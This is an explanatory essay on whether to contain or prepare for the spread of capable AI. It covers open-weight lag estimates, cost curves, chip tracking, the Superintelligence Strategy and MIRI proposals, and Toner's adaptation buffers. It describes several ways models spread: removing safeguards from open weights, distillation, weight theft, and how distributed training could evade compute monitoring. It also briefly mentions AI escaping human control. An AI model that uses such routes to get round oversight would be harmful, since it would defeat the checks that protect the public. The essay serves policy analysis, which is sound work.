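# Restricting powerful AI or preparing for its spread: the debate when no one can monopolize it

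## Why capable AI spreads, and the two ways to respond

When one developer builds a highly capable AI model, other companies, other countries and eventually private individuals can usually use models of about the same ability within months or a few years. Governments, AI companies and researchers disagree over whether to prevent that spread or prepare for it, most sharply when the abilities could do great harm. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

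A model of this kind is a file containing billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are adjusted during training. Anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model. A *closed model* stays with its developer, and everyone else uses it through a website or programming interface, where the developer can monitor requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models open source, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that the term traditionally means the code and training data are available too, and many developers withhold these. The weights matter most for risk because a user who has them can train the safeguards away at little cost, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

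The *frontier* means the most capable models at a given time. The *lag* is the time between a closed model reaching some capability and an open-weight model matching it. *Containment* is the attempt to restrict a capability to approved holders indefinitely. Here the word does not refer to sealing an AI system inside a test environment. The policy programme that pursues containment is called nonproliferation, after the effort to limit nuclear weapons. *Managed diffusion* is the attempt to influence how fast a capability spreads, who gets it first and which defences use it, on the assumption that it will spread.

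### Three kinds of monopoly that nobody has

The United States and China both build highly capable models, so if either government restricts its own developers, the other country's can continue. Chinese companies also release much of their work for free. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro as open-weight models released in April 2026 without restrictions on use.

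The leading AI companies are close to one another in capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models on a single scale of capability. The ten best, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another. The frontier was rising by about 0.55 units a year, so 0.2 units corresponds to a little over four months of progress. On those figures, a company that declines to train or sell a dangerous model can expect a competitor to match it within a year.

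Small groups cannot train a frontier model, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, they need only the hardware to run it. Increasingly, ordinary hardware is enough. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to fit on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

No single policy will work on all of these actors. A treaty might bind two governments, and a licensing law might bind a dozen companies, but neither does much about a person with a copy of a model on a hard drive. Licence terms are weak too. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly prohibited.

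### Four routes out of the laboratory

Capable AI spreads fastest through open release. When Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, everyone who downloaded them got the product of a training run that few of them could have paid for. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes this kind of spread as irreversible, since a developer can later change the terms of a service but not those of weights it has already published.

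In independent replication, another developer trains its own model of similar ability. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3. US export controls limited DeepSeek's access to high-end chips, yet the final training run for this 671-billion-parameter model took only 2.788 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H800 chips, not counting earlier experiments. Replicators seldom start from nothing, because ideas spread through papers, leaks and employees who change jobs. Papers have become less informative, however. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but, as Pilz and colleagues note, disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023.

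Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Because it doesn't require the stronger model's weights, some of a closed model's ability can spread through the ordinary sale of access to it. The later dispute over US chip controls is partly about how far organized distillation campaigns have gone.

The last route is theft. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, states or major terrorist groups may try to break into leading developers' systems and copy the weights of their best models. A thief has reasons to keep the weights private, so one rival can get a frontier model without the public or the victim noticing.

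Each route needs its own barrier. Limits on chips slow replication, monitoring of accounts can catch distillation, and better security protects against theft. Only the developer, or a law that binds the developer, can prevent open release. If a government blocks three of these routes, the capability can still spread through the fourth.

### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper while the frontier gets dearer

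Replication gets easier every year even if nobody publishes, imitates or steals anything. Pilz and colleagues explain why with a simple model. Hardware turns an investment of *i* dollars into a budget of *b* computing operations, so *b = h(i)*. Algorithms turn that budget into a level of performance, so *p = a(b)*. Putting the two together:

*p = a(h(i))*

Over time, chips deliver more operations per dollar, and better algorithms deliver more performance per operation. A given level of performance therefore requires less investment, so actors who couldn't afford it before can now reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. The same improvements also increase the performance that a given investment can buy. This *performance effect* benefits everyone, including those already ahead.

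For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. During that time, the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation required for that accuracy every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost about 3.6-fold a year, or roughly 160-fold over four years, which is close to the actual 200-fold drop.

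Suppose that some ability, "Capability X" in the paper, appears once performance passes a threshold. The biggest spenders cross it first. Further gains in efficiency then lower the cost, so companies with moderate budgets can cross it as well, and eventually an individual can. By then the biggest spenders have moved on to better models, which cost more to train. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

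The model depends on better performance remaining useful. Where it stops being useful, the leader's advantage shrinks. Software that reads handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and has had little room to improve since. A brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) applies a similar argument to AI in general: if each additional dollar of computation buys less improvement than the last, "meek" models with modest budgets will approach the best ones over time. It matters who is right, because a defender who relies on having better AI than the attacker needs the leader's advantage to last. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders near a performance ceiling could still run many more copies of a model than an attacker can. They also doubt that superior models would be enough in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

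Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the same two trends in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* to distinguish *frontier targets* from *fixed-capability targets*. A policy with a frontier target applies to whichever systems are the most advanced at the time, while one with a fixed-capability target applies to any system that reaches a certain level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a pathogen, no matter who has it or when. Export controls on chips can plausibly serve a frontier target by reducing the number of players who build clusters of hundreds of thousands of leading chips. But they can't stop someone with eight graphics processors in a basement, which will eventually be enough hardware to reach a given fixed capability.

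She compares AI with an imaginary nuclear age in which a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin with mines and enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology did not develop that way, which is one reason nonproliferation has been feasible there.

### From $100 million to $1 million

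How much time the access effect leaves depends on how fast the cost of training a model with a given ability falls, a rate researchers have not firmly established. If a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million to train at first, that cost must fall 100-fold to reach $1 million, which a small company or a well-funded criminal group could afford. If the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, this takes log 100 divided by log *r* years.

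A rate of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, which found that the computation needed in pre-training (the first and longest phase of training) to reach a given ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. The figure excludes improvements in later phases of training, where developers have since found many of their gains. A rate of 6 represents the kind of faster progress that Ho and colleagues found in December 2025 using their common scale. They describe their estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. The scale adds uncertainty because it reduces every kind of ability to one number.

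The rate of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Its author selected models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached some level of ability with less training computation than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them for each level. Averaging the lines with subjective weights gives 60 times a year, while the median is 16. For the following year, the author expects about 20 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

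| Yearly fall in cost | Wait from $100 million to $1 million | Basis of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 6.6 years | Low end of the interval from MIRI |
| 3x | 4.2 years | Pre-training only, 2012–2023 |
| 6x | 2.6 years | Faster progress, in the direction of Ho and colleagues |
| 20x | 1.5 years | Central expectation from MIRI |
| 60x | 1.1 years | Weighted average from MIRI |
| 200x | 0.9 years | High end of the interval from MIRI |

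A policy that needs five years to take effect fits only the top row, while one that needs eighteen months just about fits most rows.

These rates are for computation, but the example applies them to dollars. Cheaper chips would shorten the waits. If the computation a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, the wait of 4.2 years at the slow historical rate would fall to about 3.2. The costs of staff, data and failed experiments would lengthen the waits. Newer models may also score higher partly because they were trained for well-known tests, which would make progress look faster than it is. The calculation also covers only replication. If someone publishes a model's weights, everyone else can use it that day without paying to train it.

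### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI estimates the actual lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) follows an S-shaped curve:

*score = σ(α(C − D))*

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how steeply scores climb as capability rises relative to difficulty. The function *σ* keeps the score between 0 and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit gives each model one capability number, so even models with no benchmark in common can be compared.

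Epoch used the index to calculate a lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. To account for statistical error in the scores, Epoch resampled the benchmark data repeatedly and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag was four months, slightly longer than the three months Epoch had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

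The 5% rule favors open-weight models. If Epoch had required the open-weight model's central estimate to be strictly higher, the lag would have been six months. The average gap was 8 points (90% interval: 7 to 11), similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag also looks longer when comparing individual models. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Four months is probably the short end of the range.

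Epoch gives two more reasons why the gap between open and closed models may be larger than estimated. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder towards the public ones, and leading closed developers do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks indicate, although part of the difference on private tests may come from outside hosting companies running open-weight models badly.

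Even a perfectly accurate average lag would be a poor guide to a particular danger, because the lag varies from one skill to another. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's list puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute has made its own estimate of the cyber lag. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months. The question of whether the overall gap also widened in late 2026 is related to the chip controls.

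The lag measures distance from the frontier, but an attacker does not need a frontier model. Epoch AI reported later that October that GLM-5.3, while half a year behind on Epoch's cyber index, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A closed model of equal skill might have refused the request or alerted its developer, so when an open-weight equivalent arrives can matter more to a criminal than when a closed model first had the skill. In biology, the benchmark can overstate the danger, because producing a pathogen takes more than answering questions about it. Pilz and colleagues note that controls on laboratory equipment and screening of DNA orders could stop an attacker who already has the knowledge.

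### The range of positions

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to keep AI that could cause catastrophes away from malicious actors indefinitely, by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into the models. Pilz and colleagues want governments to oversee the largest developers, prepare for most capabilities to spread, and develop ways to restrict the few that heavily favour attackers. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of release, in which a developer opens a model only as far as evidence of its safety allows. Toner accepts targeted delays and would use the time to strengthen society's defences before a capability becomes common. Defensive accelerationists want to speed up the technologies that protect people, so that less depends on who holds the strongest AI. Many open-source advocates hold that developers should be free to publish their weights,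 and that trying to stop the spread would be draconian and would fail.

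## The 2025 Superintelligence Strategy: keeping dangerous models from rogue actors

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out one of the fullest plans for containment. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They want to keep the most dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, by adapting the methods governments use against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

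The paper also argues that the United States and China can deter each other from seizing sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Terrorists are less predictable than states, so the paper proposes limiting their capabilities through nonproliferation.

### Chips, weights and users

The nonproliferation chapter begins with compute security. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium. Anyone selling high-end chips would apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres and compare the chips there with the declared stock, helped by tamper-evident cameras. They would also check that chips declared broken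 were out of use, since an owner could otherwise resell them secretly.

The chips themselves could help limit smuggling. A chip can work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known landmarks, and that is usually enough to tell which country it is in. New firmware, the low-level code that controls the hardware, could make a chip shut down outside its permitted area, ask for fresh authorization at intervals, connect only to approved chips, or refuse to train models without permission. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these measures to leave smugglers with fewer working chips, though they don't expect any of them to be foolproof.

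Information security covers model weights and the research ideas behind them. Some measures are mundane, such as multi-factor authentication, automatic screen locks and closed blinds during internal presentations. Others would need the government to let companies vet staff more thoroughly than the law now allows, and security agencies to tell them how foreign hackers operate. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls for companies to withstand well-resourced terrorists and insiders who would leak weights on principle, but it considers keeping out a superpower's spies implausible. Trying to do so could take years and would push out the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies.

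"Superintelligence Strategy" treats the publication of a dangerous model as a greater concern than its theft by a rival state, because a published model reaches terrorists too. It therefore proposes an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. This ban, which in Helen Toner's terms is a fixed-capability target, is the chapter's main answer to open release.

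*Superintelligence Strategy* groups the remaining measures under the term "AI security". They apply to people using a closed model through its developer's service. Developers train the model to refuse requests that would help terrorists, filter its inputs and outputs, and add "circuit breakers" that interrupt it when its internal processing involves weapons. Some systems with these safeguards have withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass them before one succeeded. A virologist with a legitimate need could get fuller access after an identity check. Government testers would also have to try the safeguards, since much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. The paper favors liability over licensing because best practice can change every year and few agencies could keep up. A developer would be presumed partly liable if its model helped someone cause mass harm.

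These measures depend heavily on one another. Filters and identity checks protect the public only while no open-weight model has the same dangerous ability, and chip tracking cannot stop a lawful developer from publishing such a model. Without the ban on release, the other measures mostly delay rogue actors' access to dangerous models. The ban would need to bind Chinese developers as well as American ones.

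### When one group is enough

In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway. The cult had limited expertise, but the attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a similar group with a capable AI adviser could make something far worse, such as a pathogen that spreads by itself.

The argument turns on numbers. Suppose *N* people have a model that could help them cause mass death, and each has a small, independent chance *p* of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is:

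*P = 1 − (1 − p)^N*

If *p*, the yearly chance that any one user causes a catastrophe, is one in a million, a hundred approved users pose a yearly risk of about 0.01%, while a million users pose a risk of about 63%. These figures are invented, but they show why proponents of restricting access care how many people have it, even if almost all of them are harmless. Another way to lower *p* is to make attempts less likely to succeed, which laboratory controls, vaccines or better-defended computers can do without changing the model or limiting who uses it.

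The main dispute is over how far defences can lower the risk, and "Superintelligence Strategy" accepts that this varies by technology. It argues that a technology that favours defenders should spread widely, that one that favours attackers but causes only local harm is debatable, and that only one that favours attackers and can cause catastrophe should be restricted. It puts biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure in the last group, because developing a cure takes longer than releasing a new pathogen, and power and water systems can run unpatched software for years. It concedes that frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser is more resilient. A general-purpose model is hard to classify under this scheme, since the same weights may be useful for securing a browser and for attacking a water plant.

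The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a general version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. One of his examples is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of metal, some glass and an electric current. Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably prevent crimes, no effective global governance exists, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would use such a weapon.

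Bostrom considers how much policing it would take to survive an invention like that. In his "high-tech panopticon," everyone wears cameras and microphones at all times, software screens the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He doesn't propose building it today, and he warns that even preparing such a system creates a risk of tyranny. But he would accept surveillance on that scale if the alternative were devastation.

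Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, is more afraid of AI's spread. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, he uses "containment" to mean the ability to control, limit and if necessary shut down a technology at any stage, which is broader than keeping it from unapproved holders. He thinks useful technologies nearly always spread, with nuclear weapons a partial exception, but insists that AI and synthetic biology must be contained. His measures include audits, treaties and using the concentrated chip industry to buy time. He fears that a catastrophe would lead frightened governments to build a surveillance state, so he looks for a narrow path that avoids both catastrophe and mass surveillance.

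Hendrycks and colleagues would monitor only chips, employees of AI companies and customers of risky services, but it is doubtful that monitoring could stay that limited. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expect controls to escalate as open-weight models catch up. To enforce nonproliferation, a government would have to restrict those models and even paid access to capable closed ones, probably by licensing each release. Kapoor and Narayanan ask proponents to say in advance how far they would go. The ban on releasing the weights of models with expert-level virology skills partly answers them by naming a level of ability, but that level becomes cheaper to reach every year.

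### What worked for uranium

Nuclear nonproliferation has a better record than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever acquired one. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, Zheng Lefeng writes that such groups were constrained by strict controls on materials and technology, by governments' duty to police companies and people on their own territory, and by a consensus among the major powers that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Kapoor and Narayanan note that nonproliferation required a permanent inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation.

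Nuclear non-proliferation was feasible because a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to get. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the regime as essentially an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something outsiders can't get elsewhere. But algorithms and trained models can be copied without limit, and companies make money by distributing them as widely as possible.

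Nuclear inspectors could also measure uranium enrichment to help distinguish civilian fuel from weapons material. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons generally use about 90%. The test was imperfect because the same centrifuges can produce both, but AI has no comparable test. A model's knowledge of how viruses evade immunity is useful to both a vaccine designer and an attacker, and measuring the model's weights can't show which of them will use it.

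Proponents reply that AI does depend on a scarce physical input, advanced chips. Nvidia dominates the design of the best ones, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their production and relies on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the computation used to train a model correlates at more than 95% with its performance on standard benchmarks, so a group without chips will not build a powerful model.

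This reply is strong on who can train a frontier model but weaker on who can have a dangerous one, because the correlation doesn't determine how much computation a given ability requires. Chips also differ from uranium because every bomb needs its own fissile material, while one training run produces a file that people can copy indefinitely. AI Frontiers considers the chip bottleneck temporary, citing smuggling and Chinese firms' incentive to build their own supply chain, though how well US chip controls have worked is a separate dispute.

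The AI Frontiers article instead favors governing AI through standards, as international bodies do for aviation and telecommunications. Standards suit banks, hospitals and airlines, which want to stay within the law, but they do much less to stop someone planning a massacre. The article can set that case aside only because it considers AI's help with weapons of mass destruction still uncertain.

### If the chips can be fewer or further apart

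Tracking works best when a dangerous model needs many chips and those chips sit together in a building that satellites can see. It becomes less effective as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed and distributed training lets developers spread one training run over many sites.

So far the second threat is small. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) finds that the largest models trained over the public internet used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest frontier models. The computation used by these projects had been growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for frontier models. If both trends held, the gap would close in five and a half years, but the author doubts they will, because someone has to supply the hardware. Based on past volunteer computing projects and the Bitcoin network, he estimates that these training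 networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and he thinks they are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

That is reassuring if a policy targets frontier models, but less so if it targets a fixed level of capability. Even if these networks stopped growing, algorithms that improved threefold a year would bring the abilities of a late-2025 frontier model within their reach in a little over six years. This estimate ignores the performance that distributed methods lose.

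Other researchers are more worried about detection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that governments could, within a decade, lose the ability to detect frontier training runs if distributed training keeps scaling. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that a developer could also divide a run among several cloud companies, none of which would see the whole, so regulators would need those companies to share information. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that dispersed training could exceed every existing or proposed limit on computation, but that chip registries combined with whistleblower programmes and inspections would make monitoring possible again.

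The remaining oversight is closer to ordinary police work, relying more on records of chip ownership and people willing to talk than on spotting large buildings. It can make a large secret project riskier and more expensive, because such a project needs many chips and employees. It offers little protection against a small group once a small number of chips is enough.

A regulator could lower the limit on computation as algorithms improve. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency with this power, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But each reduction would bring smaller machines under supervision, eventually including personal computers.

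### MIRI's answer: restrict the research too

The strictest proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025), tries to stop algorithms from improving. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues mainly fear an AI that escapes human control, but they argue that the agreement would also reduce misuse.

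The agreement would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 computing operations, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Countries would have 120 days to find and register their clusters. The proposal cites the IAEA, which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, as a precedent.

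Their own figures show why these limits would not be enough. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to carry out 10^24 operations and about a week to carry out 10^22. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then in a little over four years a cluster too small to require registration could do in a week what now takes it two years. A single breakthrough could make this happen sooner. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required about sevenfold.

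The proposal would prohibit research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The ban would also cover research on better AI chips, new ways to manufacture them, and distributed training methods that would let developers escape monitoring. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery could continue. The proposal estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted fields, so governments could check compliance by interviewing them, tracking where they work and protecting whistleblowers.

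Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would give up beneficial AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also acknowledge that inspections might leak secrets and that governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers. But they argue that the present course is more dangerous for liberty, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument depends on superintelligence being near and controllable by its owners. Someone who expects neither would weigh a large new system of controls against a much smaller danger.

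The proposal also comes too late to contain the models already in circulation. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 limit and published the weights of many of them. The agreement would forbid large modifications to these models, but the proposal accepts that nobody can stop people from using them. The agreement could still keep dangerous capabilities out of future open-weight models.

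Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium for a different reason. They argue that militaries want the same abilities that would trigger the halt, and that a treaty without verification would be ineffective. Scher and colleagues have tried to provide a way to verify compliance, but they concede that the political will does not yet exist.

### Could Washington and Beijing do it together?

Both plans need China's cooperation, which Hendrycks and colleagues think is plausible because rivals have cooperated before. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped secure Russia's loose nuclear and chemical materials under the Nunn–Lugar programme, since neither country wanted terrorists to have them. If the United States began to guard AI chips as closely as those materials, China might do the same.

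The Brookings essays come from a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Kyle Chan proposes that the US and Chinese governments agree on common safeguards for deployed models, so that an attacker cannot switch to whichever country's system is more permissive. They could also share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, and keep an emergency line open in case a terrorist group disguised an attack on one country as the work of the other. Chan notes that the two countries have had limited cooperation before against terrorism, cybercrime and drugs.

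The Chinese contributors agree that the interest is shared but attach conditions. Qi Haotian wants cooperation to begin with narrow problems, proceed in small steps, and avoid holding back poorer countries' development. Zheng considers a bilateral deal necessary but far from sufficient, because attackers would move to the least regulated systems anywhere in the world. He would build on it with a wider framework under the United Nations. Cooperation has achieved little so far. The first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced nothing substantive. Later that year the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, a commitment Zheng calls largely symbolic.

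Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor, expects AI and biology to be harder to regulate than nuclear technology because laboratories and computers lack large, distinctive footprints. He doubts that information-sharing and safety standards will be enough while the great powers are turning the same technologies against each other, and he urges China and Taiwan to find a political settlement.

Shared safeguards and warnings about known attackers look achievable, since neither side would have to slow its own development. These measures would work mainly on closed models, whose developers can see who is using them. None of the four essays proposes a limit on publishing weights. Qi opposes broad restrictions on the spread of capabilities, and Zheng warns against comprehensive regimes of technology denial. The ban on releasing expert-virologist models would require Beijing to restrain companies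 that give away some of the world's best open-weight models, and nothing in the essays suggests it would agree.

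## Adaptation buffers: using the delay before a capability spreads

If no government can stop every capable developer from publishing, terrorists will eventually have access to the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep from them. Toner wrote her 2025 essay partly in reply to their plan, and she thinks society should prepare for this instead of trying to postpone it forever.

Toner accepts most of the case for nonproliferation. She agrees that AI is getting better at coding and scientific research, and that those skills could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen. She also agrees that enough people want to do such things that some will try, and that society can't reliably stop them at present. She rejects only the conclusion that managing the danger requires keeping such models from spreading.

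Her own argument builds on the falling cost of any fixed capability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. She says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop only a couple of years later. A government that wants to deny the capability must therefore supervise more developers, machines and transactions over time. This supervision becomes more invasive as it reaches ordinary people, and it also becomes less effective because it misses more of them. The number of developers has already grown. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3 about four years after GPT-3 appeared.

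Toner's argument against restricting access is weaker for the first year or two after a capability appears. A ban on publishing models with expert virology skills would at first bind only the few companies able to train one, so enforcing it would not require searching people's homes. Toner objects to keeping such restrictions after many more groups can train these models.

She also criticizes open-source advocates who reject restriction but propose nothing to deal with the attacks. She proposes using the *adaptation buffer*, the time between learning that a dangerous capability is coming and its becoming widely available. During that time, governments could teach infrastructure operators about the attacks they will soon face, companies could build the newest AI into widely used security software, and both could plan how to recover from a major attack. She also suggests screening DNA orders,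 stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring to protect against biological threats. Toner is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these ideas as sketches, but much of the work they describe doesn't require AI.

### When a buffer is long enough

A buffer is long enough for a particular threat if defenders can finish their work before it ends. Toner doesn't write this as a formula, but the condition is:

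*t_spread − t_warning ≥ D*

Here *t_warning* is the date when it becomes clear that AI will soon have the capability, *t_spread* is the date when attackers can easily get it, and *D* is the time needed to deploy an adequate defence. The left side is the buffer.

The buffer has two parts. The forecast lead, *F*, runs from the warning to the first model with the capability. The lag, *L*, covers the rest. So the condition becomes:

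*F + L ≥ D*

Epoch AI's average of four to six months is an estimate of *L* alone. If experts see a capability coming a year ahead, the buffer is a year longer than the lag. If nobody notices the capability until months after a model has it, *F* is negative and the buffer is shorter than the lag.

Suppose the lag is six months, roughly what Epoch AI found for cyber skills, and a defence takes 18 months to deploy. The table shows how defenders could close the 12-month gap. Apart from the lag, the figures are invented.

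| Change | Forecast lead | Lag | Buffer | Time to deploy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 months | 6 months | 6 months | 18 months | 12 months late |
| Earlier forecast | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 6 months late |
| Earlier forecast and later release | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months | On time |
| Earlier forecast and faster defence | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months | On time |

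Toner supports both ways of lengthening the buffer. To get earlier forecasts, she wants more trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. When she wrote, OpenAI had reported that its Deep Research system was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. She took this as a clear forecast and concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments could get hints even earlier if developers reported their use of computing power and registered large training runs. Forecasting doesn't require rivals' consent or delay useful products, but a false alarm would waste money and make people less likely to act on the next warning.

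Later release is harder to arrange because a capability can spread as soon as one developer releases it. If four of the five companies able to publish a model wait a year, the fifth can still end the buffer by publishing tomorrow. Waiting also has drawbacks even when everyone cooperates. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) note in *Beyond Glasswing* that it slows the spread of useful innovations, makes developers' claims about their models harder to check, and divides organizations into those with access and those without.

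A faster defence reduces the buffer that society needs. Some work on defences can start before anyone knows the exact threat. Toner proposes, for example, treatments that work against many pathogens and factories that can quickly scale up production of a new vaccine, both of which would shorten *D*.

In practice, *D* varies among defenders. A browser company can send a fix to its users within days, while a small hospital may need months to test the same fix on old equipment. A buffer that is long enough for the company can therefore be much too short for the hospital.

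The condition also covers only one threat at a time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers a series of threats, comparing the interval between consequential new capabilities with the time needed to assess and respond to each one. If the interval is shorter than the response time, responses overlap. For example, if a new threat appeared every six months and each response took 18 months, governments would have to run three responses at once. This overlap doesn't prove that safeguards are inadequate, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour and developers may delay deployment.

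### What Toner concedes

Toner would keep some restrictions. She considers the existing lag between closed and open-weight models valuable and supports limited, targeted efforts to extend it. She also thinks that many people who call for nonproliferation would settle for something similar, such as delaying open releases by a year or two. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception, since they explicitly want indefinite denial. In her experience, many advocates of nonproliferation worry at least as much about AI escaping human control as about terrorists, but they talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable.

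Her argument doesn't apply to policies aimed at the frontier, such as chip export controls. Similarly, she doubts that firmware restricting what chips can do would stop terrorists, but she thinks it might help the United States and China verify an agreement.

She accepts that adaptation could fail. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption and a geopolitical crisis, she would not be optimistic about society's chances. Even a single threat could cause enormous damage if the buffer were very short or if infrastructure operators could not change their practices.

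She is even less confident about AI that acts against its makers' wishes. People have long adapted to criminals' use of tools, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves. A buffer is also designed for dangers that start when outsiders get the model, but an AI that escapes its developer's control is dangerous before anyone else has a copy.

### From a new model to a stolen weapon design

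Bernardi and colleagues offer a systematic way to look for defences. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability at a given level of spread. They compare it with adapting to climate change, which reduces the damage from warming, whereas cutting emissions reduces the warming itself.

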